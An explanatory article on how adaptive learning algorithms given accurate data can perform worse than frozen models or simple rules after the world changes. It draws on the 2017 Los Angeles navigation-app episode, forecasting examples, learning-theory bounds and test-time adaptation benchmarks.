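# When accurate data misleads a learning algorithm: adaptation that does worse than a baseline after the world changes

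## What it means for accurate data to mislead a learner

Many prediction systems keep learning from new data after deployment, which usually keeps them accurate as the world changes. But sometimes the new data are correct, the algorithm updates on them as intended, and its predictions still end up worse than those of a copy of the same model that was never updated, or worse than a rule anyone could apply by hand. This happens because the world has changed in a way the designers did not foresee.

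A well-known but untidy case comes from the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017. LAFD's *Skirball Fire Update* (2017) reports that firefighters responded to a brush fire beside Interstate 405 at 4:52 a.m. on 6 December. Authorities shut the freeway and ordered people out of a 3.2-square-mile zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Return of powerful winds poses ‘extreme fire danger’ across Southern California* (2017). Thousands of commuters needed another way through the hills. That night the Times wrote that police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were "steering users onto more open routes", meaning streets in the burning neighbourhoods. Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017) and many others quoted the sentence.

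Most of the criticism fell on Waze, a Google-owned app. It estimates traffic from the GPS positions of its users' phones and reroutes drivers when it detects congestion, as *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) explains. On a normal morning, a clear side street is a good substitute for a jammed freeway. But the app would also pick streets that were quiet because people had fled, according to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017). The newspaper's reporter asked Waze for directions to the Getty Center that Wednesday and got a route into Bel Air, past a junction where a police officer was stopping cars.

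Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo replied that the fires were moving so fast that the company had a tough time keeping up with them (Carrier Management, 2017). By Friday afternoon Waze had marked about 443 road segments as closed, and it said in a statement printed in Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) that "the process worked as efficiently as it could".

It is unclear how many drivers the apps endangered. A police spokeswoman told Jalopnik (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*) that she knew of no specific case of an app leading someone to a fire, and that the warning was preventive. But Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent. The claim that the streets were empty is also partly conjecture. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone*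 (2017) offered empty streets only as a possible explanation, and the Los Angeles Times described streets inside the zone jammed with people looking for a detour. Perhaps the streets emptied and then filled again, but none of these accounts draws on the app's routing records.

If the common account is right, the traffic data were correct, and the app showed empty streets as empty. The mistake was to treat a clear road as a good route. That rule had served commuters well because clear roads are nearly always safe, but on 6 December this one assumption was wrong. Ignoring live traffic would have been safer, though this is a judgement, since nobody compared drivers who used the apps with drivers who did not. A driver without live traffic data would have lost time at the freeway closure, and the police already had a simple rule, repeated by the NZ Herald, that drivers should follow officers'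 directions and obey roadblocks.

The Waze case is also untidy because one of the app's inputs was accurate and another, a list of closed roads, was incomplete. The list was late because reports from officers in the field passed through several checks before the city sent them on. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from cleaner settings.

### Clean data, adaptive algorithms and baselines

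*Clean data* record what they are meant to record, with no errors, gaps or tampering. A reading in clean data may no longer predict what it used to.

An *adaptive algorithm* changes its own parameters or estimates as new data arrive. Waze's traffic estimate is adaptive in this sense, although nothing in the reports suggests that its rule for turning traffic into routes changed that week. Many adaptive methods base their current estimate on a *window* of past data, such as the last thirty days of sales. Some need the true outcomes, which often arrive only after a *label delay*. Others update a deployed model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives, which is called *test-time adaptation*. *Refinement* is a broader term for any update, retraining or added component meant to improve on a simpler *baseline*. The baseline may be a simple rule, the conventional method in the field, or a *frozen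 model*, whose parameters are no longer updated.

The choice of baseline can change whether adaptation appears to help. Electricity, a standard test set for adaptive classifiers, records half-hourly price movements in an Australian power market. Each label shows whether the price is above its average over the previous 24 hours. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) tested two classifiers on it, with and without a component that detects change, and found that the detector brought a significant gain for both. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) compared a different classifier, also with a change detector, against a rule that predicts that the next label will match the current one. The rule scored 85.33% and the adaptive classifier 81.23%. On Poker-hand, another common test set, the gap was wider, with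 the rule scoring 74.51% and the classifier 61.96%.

These results are consistent, because adaptation can improve a classifier and still leave it less accurate than a one-line rule. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) traces the rule's success to the labels, which tend to repeat from one half-hour to the next. It also points out that a classifier with a worthless change detector can score well on such data. This is probably because each false alarm discards the older data and leaves the model with only the last few labels, so it comes to resemble the one-line rule. High accuracy on Electricity is therefore weak evidence that adaptation works. The rule also depends on knowing the previous outcome, which would be unavailable if labels arrived a day late.

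Each baseline tests something different. Comparing the updated model with a frozen copy isolates the effect of updating. Comparing it with a simple rule tests whether the whole system is worth having, and comparing it with the conventional method tests whether switching was worthwhile. The comparison can also include costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) examines when retraining is better than keeping the older model, counting both the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. It criticises an earlier method, CARA, for estimating future performance as though the data were almost stationary, an assumption that a sudden change violates.

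### What can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that counts the vehicles in each lane. If traffic grows, the controller receives counts that were rare in its training data. A model that had learned the right response across the full range of counts would still respond correctly, but one trained only on light traffic would have to extrapolate.

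In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. When flu accounts for 5% of a clinic's patients, a feverish patient has flu about 30% of the time. If an epidemic raises flu's share to 30% without changing these fever rates, a feverish patient has flu about 77% of the time.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X). *Drift Happens* (2026) describes it as identical inputs corresponding to different labels at different times. In the empty street example, the same traffic reading went with a quick drive on Tuesday and a roadblock on Wednesday. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too, as the flu example shows, but each outcome still produces the same distribution of inputs, so correcting for the new outcome frequencies is enough. Some papers define the term more broadly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking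 Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while *CaDrift* (2026) separates "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, which is covariate shift.

Whether a relation has drifted depends on which inputs the model can use. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists "confounder drift" among the forms of real drift, where a confounder is a hidden cause that affects both input and outcome. The fire was a confounder because it both emptied streets and made them dangerous. If a routing model had also received the location of the fire's edge as an input, the relation between its inputs and danger could have stayed the same that morning.

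### How fast it changes, and whether it changes back

Shifts also differ in pace. CaDrift calls a change *abrupt* when it happens in a single time step and *gradual* when old and new conditions coexist before the new ones take over, as when customers move one by one to a new payment method. *Incremental* change alters conditions slightly at every step, as steady inflation does with prices. *Recurring* change brings back an old condition. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives public transport on weekdays and weekends as an example.

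A *transient shock* is a change that reverses after a short time. For example, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the 405 was closed for about eight and a half hours, from just after 5 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. During a shock, an algorithm cannot reliably tell it from a lasting change, because both produce the same data until the shock reverses.

How long the past lingers in an estimate is a matter of arithmetic, which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) sets out. Take a method with a fading memory, which multiplies the weight of everything it has seen by a factor α at each step. If conditions jump from A to B, and C_A and C_B are the values the estimate would settle at under each, then after n new observations the expected estimate is

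αⁿ C_A + (1 − αⁿ) C_B

With α = 0.9, half of the old value is gone after about 6.6 steps, and about a tenth remains after 22. A sliding window of W observations drops the last trace of A after exactly W steps. Both methods discount by age alone, so when A returns they must learn it again as if it were new. Traces of a shock also stay in the estimate after the shock has ended, which is one way adapting can do worse than not adapting.

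Adaptation can still be useful. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says continual updating works well for speech recognition, machine translation and web search. These services keep receiving fresh data, and no single decision carries high stakes.

### Neighbouring failures

Several other problems can ruin a model's predictions, and they need different remedies. One is *dirty data*, which contains errors or gaps, like Waze's late list of closures. Correcting the data fixes this problem, at least in principle, but doesn't help when the data is already clean.

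*Poisoning* is deliberate, as in the 2015 work on Waze, in which fake devices report traffic that does not exist. The result may look much like a real jam to the app, but the data are false. CSET's essay somewhat blurs the distinction between false data and accurate data that misleads. It groups the hacked Associated Press account that announced explosions at the White House in 2013 with the upheaval of shopping habits under COVID-19, because in both "a previously reliable signal became unreliable". That is true, but the tweet was a lie, whereas the shopping records were presumably accurate.

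*Overfitting* can occur without any change in the world. The model learns accidents of its training sample along with the pattern, so it does badly on new data from the same source. Testing on held-out data from that source usually reveals overfitting, but it cannot reveal a shift that has not happened yet.

The *decay of a frozen model* is the most closely related failure and the most familiar. The model's errors increase because conditions change and the model does not. Drift Happens studies how well models perform on later data, and argues that the outcome depends on the model's design as well as the size of the drift. Decay is a good reason to use adaptive methods, and the one usually given. In the failure discussed here, though, the adapted model does worse than the frozen one would have.

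### Falling, and falling below the baseline

"Accuracy fell" and "accuracy fell below the baseline" are different findings, and only the second shows that a refinement did harm. Suppose that a model has accuracy A before a change. Afterwards a frozen copy scores F and the adapting version scores D. Then

A − D = (A − F) + (F − D)

The first bracket is how much the loss of an unadapted model rises when the world changes. When it is positive, the change was a *harmful shift*. The second bracket is how much adapting raises or lowers the loss. When it is positive, the adapting model does worse than its own unadapted copy, which is what *collapse* means here, however small the gap. A few invented figures, in percentage points, show how freely the two can vary.

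| Case | Before (A) | Frozen copy after (F) | Adapting model after (D) | Total fall (A − D) | Loss from adapting (F − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift, adapting helps | 90 | 70 | 80 | 10 | −10 |
| Harmful shift, adapting hurts | 90 | 85 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Harmless shift, adapting hurts | 90 | 90 | 84 | 6 | 6 |
| Task gets easier, adapting hurts | 90 | 95 | 92 | −2 | 3 |

In the first case, accuracy drops by ten points, but the adaptive method still does better than the baseline. Many reports of models "failing" after a change give only the total drop, which isn't enough to distinguish the first case from the second. If the baseline is a simple rule or a conventional method, the split no longer isolates the effect of updating, because the two methods may have differed before the change. The test is still to score both on the same data after the change.

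In the last case accuracy goes up, so anyone who tracks only the deployed model's score will see an improvement. They will notice the three lost points only if somebody has kept the old model running alongside it.

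## Why adapting to a change can cost more than ignoring it

A bus line carries 500 passengers a day. A rail strike adds 100 a day for a few days, and then the number returns to 500. The counts are accurate throughout. The operator can update its daily forecast from the counts or leave it at 500, and the better choice depends mostly on how long the strike lasts.

A standard way to follow the counts is exponential smoothing:

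S(t+1) = S(t) + a(y(t) − S(t))

Here S(t) is the forecast for day t, y(t) is that day's count, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the forecast moves towards the latest count. The forecast is a fading memory of the kind described earlier. The baseline forecasts 500 every day.

### A shock that comes and goes

Suppose the jump has size d and lasts L days, and ignore ordinary day-to-day noise. On the first day both forecasts miss by d, since neither could have anticipated the strike. After that the adaptive forecast's error shrinks each day by the factor r = 1 − a, so the errors run d, rd, r²d and so on. When the strike ends, the forecast is too high by d(1 − r^L), and this excess then fades at the same rate. Squaring the errors and adding them up gives

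- during the shock: d²(1 − r^(2L))/(1 − r²)
- after the shock: d²(1 − r^L)²/(1 − r²)
- in total: 2d²(1 − r^L)/(1 − r²)

The baseline's total is Ld², all of it during the shock.

Dividing both totals by d² leaves the baseline with L. Since (1 − r^L)/(1 − r) equals the sum 1 + r + … + r^(L−1), the adaptive total becomes twice that sum divided by 1 + r. For L = 1 this is 2/(1 + r), which is always more than the baseline's 1, so adapting loses. For L = 2 both totals are 2, a tie. For longer shocks, no term after the first is larger than r, so the sum is at most 1 + (L − 1)r. Twice this bound is less than L(1 + r) by (L − 2)(1 − r), which is positive from L = 3 onwards, so adapting wins. These outcomes are the same for any size of jump and any value of a.

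The figures for a = 0.3 and d = 100 are:

| Days of shock | Adaptive, during | Adaptive, after | Adaptive, total | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,765 | 11,765 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 14,900 | 5,100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 17,301 | 8,464 | 25,765 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 18,477 | 11,323 | 29,800 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 19,592 | 18,516 | 38,108 | 100,000 |

In the one-day case, the extra 1,765 comes from reacting to a change that is already over. In the two-day case, adapting saves 5,100 on the second day of the strike but loses the same amount in the days afterwards.

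The result of such a comparison therefore depends on which days it includes. The adaptive forecast did worse than the baseline in every row if the comparison covers only the days after the strike, but in no row if it stops when the strike ends.

The two-day break-even point also depends on squaring the errors. Squaring penalises a few large misses more than a long run of small ones, which favours the adaptive forecast. With absolute errors and a = 0.3, adapting still gives a larger total error than ignoring a five-day shock (555 against 500), and gives a smaller one only if the shock lasts at least six days (588 against 600 at six days).

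### When the outcomes arrive late

So far each day's count has been available in time for the next day's forecast. Suppose instead that the counts arrive late and the operator applies the same update whenever one comes in. If S now stands for how far the forecast is above the old level, the adaptive forecast's total squared error exceeds the baseline's by

(sum of S² over all days) − 2d × (sum of S over the days of the shock)

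The first sum is the error added by moving the forecasts at all, and a delay does not change it. The second is the error avoided by having raised forecasts during the strike. A delay pushes the raised forecasts later, so fewer of them fall within the strike.

For the four-day strike, the baseline's total is still 40,000. The adaptive total is 29,800 with no extra delay, but if the counts come one day late it rises to 42,940, which is worse than the baseline. It reaches 53,140 with two days' delay and 59,140 with three or more.

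If feedback arrives only after the shock has ended, the credit is zero and adapting does worse than ignoring the shock for any a, d and L. A smaller a reduces the loss but cannot remove it. This applies to a lender that waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, if the shock lasts less than a year. Unlabelled inputs, such as new loan applications, arrive immediately, but they generally cannot show whether a model's accuracy has fallen.

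### How much of the past to use

Noise adds to the error of an adaptive forecast, because a forecast that follows the data also follows their random variation. If the counts have noise variance s², exponential smoothing adds a·s²/(2 − a) to the squared error of every forecast, even when nothing has changed. With a = 0.3 and s = 10, this adds 17.6 to each day's squared error.

Averaging more observations reduces this cost but makes the estimate staler. Take a forecast that is the mean of the last w observations, when the true level rises by g each day. The observations in the window are on average (w + 1)/2 days old, so the forecast is too low by g(w + 1)/2. Beyond the noise in the next observation itself, which no method can remove, the expected squared error is

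s²/w + g²(w + 1)²/4

For s = 10 and g = 1 this gives:

| Window w | From noise | From staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 101.00 |
| 3 | 33.33 | 4.00 | 37.33 |
| 6 | 16.67 | 12.25 | 28.92 |
| 12 | 8.33 | 42.25 | 50.58 |
| 30 | 3.33 | 240.25 | 243.58 |

The best window is six days, with an excess error of 28.9. If the level then stops rising, the error from stale data disappears but the error from noise remains, so the six-day window still has an excess error of 16.7 per forecast. Averaging the last hundred observations at the new level would reduce that to 1. The six-day window is therefore too short once the level is stable, and the method itself includes no signal for the operator to lengthen it.

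Even during a steady drift, the six-day window takes until the sixth day to beat a frozen forecast that had the starting level exactly right. On the fifth day of the drift, the frozen forecast's excess error is 25 and the window's is 27.8. On the sixth day the figures are 36 and 28.9, and the gap keeps growing after that. So it would have been better to ignore a drift that stops and reverses within five days.

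### A model with no term for the shock

Smoothing and averaging estimate only a level, so a shock can only raise or lower their forecasts. A model with more terms, but none for the shock, can also represent the shock as the wrong kind of change, because fitting assigns the shock's effect to the terms the model has.

Suppose the bus operator fits a straight line by least squares to ten daily counts. The first nine are 500 and the tenth, on the day of a one-day strike, is 600. The line can represent a level and a trend but not a strike, so the fit turns part of the jump into growth of about 5.5 passengers a day. The line forecasts 540 passengers for day 11 and 589 for day 20, but the true count on both days is 500. A plain average of the ten counts would have given 510 for both days.

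Least squares makes this worse in two ways. It squares the errors, so one miss of 100 counts as much as a hundred misses of 10, and the line tilts to reduce the large miss. Points farther from the middle of the record also affect the slope more. If the same strike had fallen on day 5, the forecast for day 11 would have been about 507. The newest observation is always at the end of the record, so it has the strongest effect on the slope when nobody yet knows whether a shock will last.

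Other terms can absorb a shock in the same way. If the operator had cut fares on the day of the strike, a model with a fare term might have attributed the extra passengers to the cut. A seasonal model can attribute a shock to the month when it happened and predict another for the same month the next year.

One remedy is to add a term for the strike day, which brings the fitted line back to a flat 500, but someone has to know there was a strike and on which days. Another is to minimise absolute instead of squared errors, which also gives a flat 500 here because the one unusual count doesn't outweigh the other nine. But it would give the same flat line if the tenth count came from the first day of a permanent rise.

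### How fast a target can move

The examples so far concern particular forecasting methods, while learning theory is about what *any* algorithm could achieve. In one standard setting, random inputs arrive one at a time, a hidden rule labels each of them correctly, and the rule may change slightly between steps, which is called concept drift. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, assume that the old and new rules disagree on a random input with probability at most Δ at each step.

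In the best general result they report, an algorithm can keep its error rate below ε if the drift Δ is at most of order ε²/k, where k is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Halving the permitted error therefore cuts the tolerable drift to a quarter, and using a more flexible model also reduces it.

Hanneke and colleagues also cite a matching limit on what any algorithm can guarantee, which Helmbold and Long proved for rules made of n separate cut-offs, each free to move within its own interval. With ten cut-offs and Δ of about 5.5% or more, every algorithm exceeds a target error of 10% on some permitted sequence of rules.

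The window trade-off reappears in this setting. If the drift rate is constant and the algorithm fits its rule to the last m examples, its error is at most of order

Δ(m + 1)/2 + k·log(m/k)/m

The first term is the drift rate times the average age of the data, as in the bus example, and the second is the error from having few examples. The best m depends on Δ, which is rarely known. Hanneke and colleagues instead choose m from the data. Roughly, their method uses the longest recent stretch on which some candidate rule makes only a few mistakes. This works because the labels contain no noise, so if even the best rule keeps making mistakes, the target must have changed.

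Noisy labels remove that clue. *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, by Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, cites earlier results in which the achievable error is of order √(kΔ) when some candidate rule fits the labels at each step, and of order ∛(kΔ) when none does. For kΔ = 0.001, these errors are about 3% and 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Crammer and colleagues also prove a lower bound, with a setup much like the bus strike. The learner has to predict on which side of a threshold each input falls. At the start of each round, an adversary secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the threshold stays where it is for the whole round. If it lands tails, the threshold moves steadily away for half the round and then returns. When the first input arrives whose label depends on the toss, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time even if it knows the adversary's strategy.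 If a single small move of the threshold can change the labels of at most 1% of inputs, each round lasts twenty steps, and every algorithm is wrong at least 1.6% of the time on average.

This bound applies both to an algorithm that never updates and to one that always does. Keeping the old threshold is wrong on tails, and assuming that it has moved is wrong on heads. The theorem shows that neither approach is safe when a lasting state and a temporary departure look the same at first. It doesn't show that adapting is worse than ignoring a change.

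A stronger adversary that could place every input right next to the threshold and choose the direction of drift at random could force any algorithm into an average error of 50%, no better than guessing. But Hanneke and colleagues show that mistakes can become rare in the long run if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of predictions. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, with inputs spread evenly around a circle, they prove that this condition is also necessary. A target that keeps moving at a constant rate, however slow, can therefore prevent the error rate from ever falling to zero.

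Forgetting old data can hurt even when the target is drifting. Crammer and colleagues simulated this with the Perceptron, a simple classifier that corrects its weights after each mistake, and the Shift Perceptron, a variant that also shrinks its old weights. The variant made about 2% more mistakes when the target drifted randomly and 4% more when the target moved steadily in one direction. When they tried to tune the variant, the best setting turned the forgetting off. A third version, the Modified Perceptron, did better than the original in both runs but worse when the data had many underlying dimensions, and they say they do not know why. The data were synthetic, and the plain Perceptron is itself adaptive, so these results compare ways of adapting and don't show how a frozen model would have done.

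### What regret compares

Another branch of theory studies repeated decisions, such as which price to set or which advertisement to show. It measures performance by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of some comparator. Low regret can mean quite different things depending on the comparator.

Learning algorithms are traditionally compared with the best single choice in hindsight. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) show how weak that standard can be. In their example, the loss from choosing x is x² during the first half of the period and x² − 2x during the second. The best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while the best *fixed* choice is 0.5. Over T steps, an algorithm that matches the best fixed choice loses T/4 more than one that switches at the right moment, an average of 1/4 per step.

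Besbes and colleagues therefore use the best choice at each step as their comparator. This standard is so demanding that, in general, no algorithm can make its average regret against it shrink to zero, as Luo, Wei and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds*. Researchers usually respond by letting the bound depend on how much the world changes. *Switching regret* bounds use the number of changes, and *dynamic regret* bounds use their total size. *Interval regret* compares the learner with the best fixed policy within a particular stretch of time, which seems the natural measure for a shock. But Luo and colleagues cite a proof that a learner that sees only the result of the option it chose cannot achieve the ideal rate on every interval at once. An algorithm tuned for long stretches may therefore do badly on short ones.

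Regret becomes harder to interpret when the learner's choices affect the world. It is usually defined by comparing the learner's losses with those a different choice would have produced at each step, given everything the learner had actually done before. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, call this "clearly inadequate" when past choices influence later losses. They instead use the losses the learner would have had if it had made the other choice all along. The two definitions give nearly the same result for a small investor whose trades do not move the market, but they would probably differ for a navigation app, because the cars it sends down a quiet street make the street busier.

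Switching between options can itself cost money, as when every trade carries a commission. A learner that sees only the result of the option it chose has to switch to find out which option is better, and it pays for each switch. This raises the best achievable regret over T steps from order √T to order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000.

None of these comparators is the model frozen before the change. Low regret against the best fixed choice still limits how far a learner can fall behind the frozen model, if that model is among the choices. Low regret against the best choice at each step is a stronger guarantee, but when the world changes a lot, even the best achievable bound can be too loose to rule out doing worse than the frozen model.

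### The price of a changing world

Besbes and colleagues measure change with a *variation budget* V, which caps the total change in losses over all steps. The change at each step is the largest difference between the old and new loss of any choice. If V grows in proportion to the number of steps T, every algorithm's worst-case regret does too. If V grows more slowly than T, some algorithms' average regret per step can still approach zero, though not as fast as in an unchanging world.

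| Costs and feedback | Unchanging world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Convex costs, noisy slope | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex costs, noisy slope | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex costs, noisy cost | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

"Strongly convex" costs curve upwards at least as sharply as some parabola, so the best choice stands out more clearly. "Noisy slope" means the learner gets a rough indication of which direction would lower the cost. Even a little change, such as V = 1 over a million steps, raises the worst-case regret in the first row from about 1,000 to about 10,000, again ignoring constants.

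The proofs of these lower bounds set up a dilemma like the one in the coin-toss argument. They divide time into batches and draw one of two nearly identical cost functions for each. A learner cannot reliably tell the two functions apart before the batch ends, but they differ enough for the wrong choice to hurt its performance substantially. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) describes a version with several options, one of which is slightly better than the rest until the batch ends. The best option then changes, possibly before the learner has found it.

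*Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) gives a particularly clear example, using auctions where the winner pays its own bid. The competing bid jumps once in each batch of rounds, at a random time. A low bid is ideal until the jump, but then loses a sizeable amount. A higher bid is safe, but wastes a little money in every round before the jump. The batch length is set so that this waste adds up to about as much as the loss from bidding low at the jump, so every strategy has a substantial loss in each batch.

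Restarting the algorithm at regular intervals and discarding what it has learned is a simple way to achieve the rates in the table. Besbes and colleagues show that, with restarts every B steps, the regret is at most the number of restarts times the algorithm's ordinary regret over B steps, plus 2BV. A shorter interval makes the algorithm relearn the same things more often but rely less on old data. For convex cost functions, the best interval is of order (T/V)^(2/3). The best length for the averaging window is similarly roughly proportional to (s/g)^(2/3), so in both cases the memory should be longer when the drift is slower.

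Choosing the interval requires guessing V, and a bad guess weakens the guarantee. Besbes and colleagues consider a learner tuned for a constant V when V actually grows as T^(1/4). Its guarantee is of order T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) for the right guess, a factor of ten over a million steps. Later work removed the need to guess in some settings, and *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) achieves the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate without requiring V in advance.

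Luo and colleagues design their algorithms to restart when a statistical test finds that another policy has done much better on recent data. One of the algorithms, ADA-GREEDY, also restarts on a fixed schedule in case the test is slow to detect a change. The researchers acknowledge that when nothing has changed, these scheduled restarts make the algorithm do worse than it would without them.

### What the worst case leaves open

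These bounds describe the worst sequence of changes that the assumptions allow, and real changes may do much less harm. Besbes and colleagues argue that most real settings are "not nearly as harsh" as the most extreme models, in which the environment can respond to each choice in the most damaging way. Their model limits the total change but still allows the worst possible arrangement of changes within that limit.

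A better bound also doesn't necessarily mean better performance in practice. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) derives a better guarantee for a modified restart method but notes that the comparison covers only the guarantees. The unmodified method's actual regret might be just as low. In simulations by Besbes and colleagues, restarting did about as well as a fixed step size or better in most cases, although the fixed-step methods had no comparable guarantee.

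A variation budget measures how much the world moves but not whether it moves back, and this is the biggest gap when choosing between adapting and standing still. Suppose bus traffic in one city rises by 100 for one day and then returns to normal. In another city it rises by 100 and, a day later, by another 100 for good. The total movement is 200 in both cities. A frozen forecast does better than exponential smoothing in the first city, but in the second it is wrong by 200 every day after the second rise. A bound that depends only on total movement is the same for both cities, and on the first day the operator can't tell which case this is. How often adapting does worse than a frozen forecast in practice therefore depends on how long real shocks last and how quickly outcomes come in, both of which have to be measured.

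## Experiments with models that adapt without labels

To measure directly when adapting does harm, researchers can run two copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, let only one update itself, and count each copy's mistakes. Most of these experiments use test-time adaptation, in which the updating copy receives the pictures but not the correct answers.

### How a model updates itself without labels

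Test-time adaptation usually has two steps. The first changes how the network rescales its internal measurements, or features. Many image networks rescale them with batch normalisation, which Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, write as

output = γ(f − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here f is a feature's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the scale γ and the offset β. A frozen network keeps the mean and variance computed from its training pictures, while an adapting network recomputes both from each new batch.

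Suppose a feature has the value +2 for cars and −2 for pedestrians, and the network reads positive values as cars. Haze then adds 3 to every value, which gives 5 for cars and 1 for pedestrians, so a frozen network labels everything a car. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is now 3, and subtracting it restores +2 and −2. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these values but not their sign.)

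The second step makes the network's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to a class and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability, and highest when every class gets the same share. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, takes the average entropy over a batch and nudges γ and β in the direction that lowers it. All the other trained parameters stay fixed.

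### Why confidence can grow while accuracy falls

The formula for entropy doesn't include the correct answer. If a network gives 60% to "car" and 40% to "pedestrian", the entropy is 0.67, using natural logarithms. Shifting the probabilities to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.33, whether the picture shows a car or a pedestrian.

With two classes, let z be the network's score for "car", so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and a positive z means "car". The slope of the entropy is then

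dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore moves z further from zero. Each update strengthens the prediction the network has just made, whether or not that prediction is correct.

This can do lasting damage because all pictures share the same parameters. Suppose cars score 1 + b and pedestrians −1 + b, where b is an adjustable offset that starts at 0. The network labels both correctly. In an evenly mixed batch, the cars push b up exactly as hard as the pedestrians push it down, so nothing changes. But a run of batches that contain only cars pushes b up every time. With a step size of 1, the result is:

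| Batches of cars so far | Offset b | Probability of "car" for a car | Probability of "car" for a pedestrian | Entropy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 77% | 31% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 84% | 41% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |

After the fifth batch, the network also labels pedestrians as cars. The next pedestrian has a score of +0.07, so its update pushes b up instead of down, and the network will make the same mistake slightly more confidently next time. Mixed batches no longer help, because both classes now push b up. During the run of cars, accuracy was perfect and entropy kept falling, so someone without the correct labels would have seen only improvement.

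Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, describe this failure as a decision boundary that moves away from one class until it passes the other. They tried entropy minimisation at three learning rates on batches grouped by class. Accuracy collapsed at two of the three rates, and the entropy curves did not show which two.

A low final entropy does not guarantee high accuracy either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a later entropy-based method, five times on blurred pictures, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of only 34.6%.

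### 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test how these models perform over a long deployment. It builds on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial distortion such as noise, blur and fog. In CCC, one distortion fades out in small steps while another grows, then the second fades as a third grows, and so on for 7.5 million images per run.

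Before the runs, the researchers measured how each combination of distortions affected ResNet-50, a standard network. They then chose sequences on which the network's accuracy without adaptation stayed roughly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%. If an adapting copy's accuracy falls steadily on one of these sequences, the decline is not caused by the images getting harder.

The table gives average accuracy over whole runs, in per cent. The first column shows results on an older benchmark, which joins the ImageNet-C distortions end to end and is a tenth as long.

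| Method | Older benchmark | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA with periodic resetting | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues tested seven published methods that train on the stream, and only EATA outperformed the frozen network at all three levels. EATA ignores uncertain or repetitive pictures and penalises moving the parameters away from their original values. ETA is the same method without the penalty. The three methods missing from the table did worse than the frozen network at every level.

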